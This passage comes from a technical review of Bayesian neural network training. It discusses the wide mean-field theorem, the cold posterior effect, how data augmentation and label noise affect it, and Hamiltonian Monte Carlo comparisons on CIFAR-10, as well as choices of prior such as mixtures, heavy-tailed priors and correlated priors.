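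Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved an extreme version. As the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the best mean-field solution makes the same predictions as the prior, whatever the training data contain. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The network is fully connected.
- Its activation function is odd, which means that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, as with the hyperbolic tangent.
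- The task is regression, with Gaussian noise of constant size on the outputs.
- Training has found the best possible mean-field distribution.

The theorem applies to odd activation functions and does not extend to all others. ReLU, the usual choice in convolutional networks, is not odd. The true posterior of a wide network also differs considerably from the mean-field solution, so the theorem describes a fault of the approximation, not of Bayesian inference in general. Coker and colleagues illustrated the effect on very simple problems, including one with only two data points, and some of their networks had 4,096,000 hidden units.

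Shen and colleagues cite both works among the reasons many researchers thought variational training could not work on large networks. IVON's results show that variational training can work on convolutional networks of practical width without a reduced penalty. These results do not contradict the theorem, because the networks do not meet its assumptions and IVON stops far from the best mean-field distribution.

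It is still unclear whether the accuracy would remain as high if the variances converged. Shen and colleagues observed that longer training seems to benefit IVON more than SGD, which is mildly encouraging. A more direct test would be to continue training until $h_0$ no longer had any influence.

### Cold posteriors

Researchers have often got round underfitting by making the posterior narrower than Bayes' rule prescribes. A temperature $T$ controls how much:

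$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \bigl(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\bigr)^{1/T}.$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior. At $T = 0.1$ it is the posterior given ten copies of every image and a narrower prior. Multiplying the KL penalty by 0.1 also counts each image ten times but leaves the prior unchanged. The two adjustments have similar effects on the example weight. The cold posterior reduces its noise from 0.05 to 0.016, and the smaller penalty reduces it to 0.018. The effects differ more for a weight along which the loss is flat. The cold posterior reduces that weight's noise from 0.1 to 0.032, while the smaller penalty leaves it at 0.1.

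In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of temperature without a mean-field Gaussian. They added scaled noise to the gradient steps so that the weights visited during training were approximately samples from the posterior. On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-20 for 1,500 passes through the data and averaged the predictions of 27 sampled networks.

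A single network trained with SGD reached 92.22% accuracy. The average of 27 networks at temperature $T = 1$ was less accurate, although it took far more computation. Both accuracy and NLL improved greatly at temperatures below 0.1, and the averaged network still beat SGD at $T = 0.0001$. A second network, which classified film reviews, did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

Inaccurate sampling does not seem to be the cause. Wenzel and colleagues tested their sampler on small artificial problems designed so that $T = 1$ is correct, and it gave the same best temperature as a more exact method. On CIFAR-10, temperatures below 1 remained best with minibatches of 32, 64, 128 and 256 images.

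Wenzel and colleagues found cooling in nearly every successful method in earlier papers, and they knew of no published work with good results at $T = 1$. Variational methods had multiplied the KL penalty by factors from one half down to 0.00001. In two sampling papers, errors in the code had cooled the posterior.

The practice has continued, for instance in the VIKING experiments of 2025 and Kim's fine-tuning tests of 2026. Shen and colleagues mostly kept $\lambda$ near the number of training images, but found that a larger value can help when fine-tuning language models on very small data sets.

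### Is the prior to blame?

Wenzel and colleagues gave every weight a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. They drew random ResNet-20 networks from this prior and ran the CIFAR-10 training images through them. Each network assigned most of the probability to the same few classes for every image. Few people would expect an image classifier to do this, so the prior does not reflect what most people believe.

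Cooling helped at every prior variance tested, so the prior's width alone does not explain the effect. A variance of 0.001 gave poor results at all temperatures. A Gaussian prior could still be the wrong shape.

They also trained fully connected networks of different depths and widths on CIFAR-10, and the best temperature fell as the networks grew. The mean-field KL penalty similarly grows with the number of weights, but it cannot be the direct cause here because these experiments used sampling.

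### Data augmentation

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, traced most of the benefit of cooling to data augmentation. When they reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues without augmentation, cooling no longer helped. Batch normalisation made little difference. Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test and judged that the benefit remained, although they called the result slightly inconclusive. Izmailov and colleagues considered $T = 1$ close to the best setting in those same results.

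Augmentation matters because applying Bayes' rule requires knowing the number of training images, and it is unclear how many an augmented data set contains. Wenzel and colleagues mirrored images at random, padded them by four pixels on each side and cropped them back to their original size. This allows 81 crop positions, or 162 versions of each image. If every version counted as a new image, the right temperature would be 1/162, or about 0.006. The versions overlap heavily, so the effective number of images must be much lower, but a temperature below 1 still seems reasonable.

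This is why VOGN multiplies the number of images $N$ by ten on CIFAR-10, and by five on ImageNet. Without the change, Osawa and colleagues found that augmentation gave slightly worse results than expected and also affected calibration. Multiplying $N$ by ten has the same effect on the best solution as dividing the KL penalty by ten:

$$10N\,\mathbb{E}_q[\bar\ell] + \mathrm{KL} = 10\left(N\,\mathbb{E}_q[\bar\ell] + \tfrac{1}{10}\mathrm{KL}\right).$$

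The exact factor mattered little as long as the strength of the prior was also adjusted. VOGN's results on augmented images therefore come from training with a reduced KL penalty, although the reduction is much smaller than in the tests by Ashukha and colleagues.

Augmentation cannot explain the result on film reviews, because Wenzel and colleagues did not augment the text. Izmailov and colleagues tested the same type of network on the same reviews and found that $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and NLL. The two groups used different sampling methods and very different priors, with a variance of 1 for Wenzel and about 1/40 for Izmailov. Either difference could explain why their results disagree.

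### Clean labels and underfitting

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, offered another explanation, arguing that common priors imply much more label noise than data sets such as MNIST and CIFAR contain. Suppose one set of weights gives an image's true class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. A single label favours the first by a factor of 1.5. If ten people would all have chosen that label, the factor is closer to $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A temperature of 0.1 gives the single label the same influence.

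Adlam and colleagues showed that in Gaussian process regression, a simpler kind of Bayesian model, a posterior at any positive temperature is equivalent to an ordinary posterior with a different prior. This equivalence does not carry over directly to classification, so they defend cold posteriors there as a better match for what people believe about the labels, even when they are not exact Bayesian inference. If they are right, cooling should help less when many labels are wrong.

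*Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) tested priors that favour weights giving confident predictions, and one nearly matched a cold posterior. The paper also cites work whose title states a more general explanation, "If there is no underfitting, there is no cold posterior effect". Cooling gives the training data more influence, so it should help only when the ordinary posterior gives the data too little.

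Underfitting is compatible with the other explanations, because each gives a reason for it. The posterior may count augmented images too few times, allow for too many wrong labels, or use a poor prior. Several of these could apply to the same network.

### Sampling the posterior more accurately

Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to find out how the true posterior behaves. This method treats the current weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push and simulates its path across the posterior in many small steps. It then accepts or rejects the new position to correct for errors in the simulation. With enough time, the accepted positions follow the true posterior.

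Izmailov and colleagues trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images without augmentation, using a Gaussian prior with variance 1/5 and a temperature of 1. Each sample from a ResNet-20 needed about 70,000 steps and took roughly an hour on 512 specialised processors. They kept 720 samples from three runs, which required more than 60 million passes through the data.

They compared the result with cheaper methods on the same network. In the table, agreement is the share of test images for which a method chose the same class as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and the last column averages over many kinds of image corruption, such as added noise:

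| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.64% | 94.01% | 70.91% |
| Mean-field Gaussian | 86.45% | 88.75% | 75.40% |
| One SGD network | 83.44% | 85.48% | 71.04% |
| 50 SGD networks, averaged | 88.49% | 91.52% | 76.99% |

(For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo itself, agreement compares one run with the other two.)

Sampling at $T = 1$ was 6.2 points more accurate than a single SGD network and also beat the average of 50 SGD networks. An ordinary Gaussian prior and a full-strength posterior can therefore work well on CIFAR-10. But these SGD networks were trained without augmentation, which lowered their accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues reached 92.22% with SGD and augmented images, which is higher than the near-exact posterior reached without augmentation. This comparison is only approximate because the networks also used different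 normalisation layers.

### Faults of the approximation and of the model

The mean-field Gaussian scored 3.2 points lower than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with the same network and a Gaussian prior of the same width, so the gap comes from the approximation or from imperfect training of it. The mean-field network still beat a single SGD network by 3.0 points with the full penalty. However, it averaged 50 samples, and its means started from a trained SGD network, so the result does not show that mean-field training would do as well from random weights. The experiment did not include dropout.

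In the samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, most weights varied about as much as they would under the prior. A mean-field Gaussian draws each weight independently, so with the same widths its noise would probably destroy the predictions. In the true posterior, the weights can vary widely as long as they vary in compatible ways. A mean-field Gaussian cannot represent these dependencies, so it must either keep its noise narrow and incur a large penalty, or widen it and underfit.

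Combining several Gaussians reduces this problem. An early version of IVON won a 2021 competition that scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The winning entry averaged five separately trained Gaussian posteriors. Shen and colleagues report that the same approach with the current version of IVON reaches 94.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, compared with 92.71% for a single Gaussian.

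The ranking changes on corrupted images, where Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was 4.5 points less accurate than the mean-field Gaussian and slightly worse than a single SGD network. A poor approximation of the posterior cannot explain this, because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo approximates the posterior more closely than the mean-field Gaussian does. The cause must be the model, which includes the prior, or the assumption that new images resemble the training images. Izmailov and colleagues found that cooling the posterior made it considerably more robust to corruption.

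The samples are not perfect either. About 91% of the predicted class probabilities on CIFAR-10 passed a standard test for agreement between runs, but the distributions of some individual weights clearly differed from run to run. Sharma and colleagues found that the runs often disagreed on corrupted images, so the runs' accuracy on those images may not match that of the exact posterior.

### How sensitive are the results to the prior?

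With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the width of the prior had surprisingly little effect. Izmailov and colleagues tried a range of prior variances on CIFAR-10, using shorter runs of 40 samples, and every one outperformed SGD. Performance dropped most when the prior was too narrow. They suggest that a wide prior makes nearly every sampled network overconfident, but that the networks' predictions differ, so their average can still be well calibrated.

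On film reviews, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a logistic prior, which allows more extreme weights. These differences are too small to matter much, especially since each comes from a single run. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the network's architecture matters far more than the prior on its weights.

This robustness probably does not carry over to mean-field training. Increasing the prior's width from 0.1 to 1 raises the penalty on the example weight from 0.82 to 2.50 nats, even though the weight's mean and noise stay the same. Across 11 million such weights, the total penalty grows by more than 18 million nats. On MNIST, whether Bayes by Backprop matched dropout depended on the choice of prior.

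### Learning the prior and mixing two Gaussians

One could avoid choosing a prior by learning its width together with the weights, as Graves had proposed. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* reports that this gave worse results. A prior has only a few parameters, so it can adapt much faster than the weights. It quickly fits their random starting values and then penalizes the weights for moving away from them.

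If the weights start with a typical size of 0.04 and a learned prior shrinks to that width, moving a weight's mean from zero to 0.2 adds $0.2^2/(2 \times 0.04^2) = 12.5$ nats to the penalty. With a fixed prior of width 0.1, the same move would add only 2 nats. A learned prior can therefore hold the network close to its starting point before the data have had much influence.

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* instead used a fixed mixture of a wide and a very narrow Gaussian. Under a single Gaussian prior of width 0.1, a weight that is switched off, with a mean of zero and noise of 0.001, incurs a KL penalty of 4.1 nats. If half of the prior's probability comes from a second Gaussian of width 0.001, the penalty falls to about $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats. For the example weight, which the network uses, it rises from 0.82 to about 1.5 nats. The lower penalty for switching a weight off and the higher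 penalty for using one may explain why the mixture regularised the MNIST networks so much better than a single Gaussian did.

### Heavy tails and correlated filters

Another approach is to look at the weights of networks that already work, as Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2021) did for networks trained with SGD in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*. In fully connected networks, very large weights were more common than a Gaussian would predict. Bayesian versions of these networks classified better and gained less from cooling the posterior when their priors had similarly heavy tails.

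*Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) gives theoretical support for heavy-tailed priors. It proves that, as the amount of data grows, the posterior converges to the true function at the best worst-case rate that any method can guarantee. The theorems hold when the data are given slightly less weight than Bayes' rule prescribes, whereas cooling gives them more. Because the theorems describe behaviour as the data grow without limit, they do not predict the accuracy of a particular network on CIFAR-10.

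In convolutional networks, Fortuin and colleagues instead found that weights at nearby positions in the same filter tended to be correlated. A Gaussian prior that includes these correlations improved the accuracy of Bayesian residual networks, but it also slightly increased the benefit of cooling the posterior. If a poor prior were the main cause of the cold posterior effect, a better prior should have reduced that benefit.

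A correlated prior may also be a poor match for Bayes by Backprop. With independent weights and a matching prior, the KL penalty can fall to zero. But if the prior expects two weights to have a correlation of 0.9, any pair of independent Gaussians costs at least

$$-\tfrac12 \ln(1 - 0.9^2) \approx 0.83 \text{ nats}.$$

This penalty would apply even if the two weights held no information from the data. To benefit fully from a correlated prior, weight-uncertainty training would probably need an approximate posterior that can also represent correlations.
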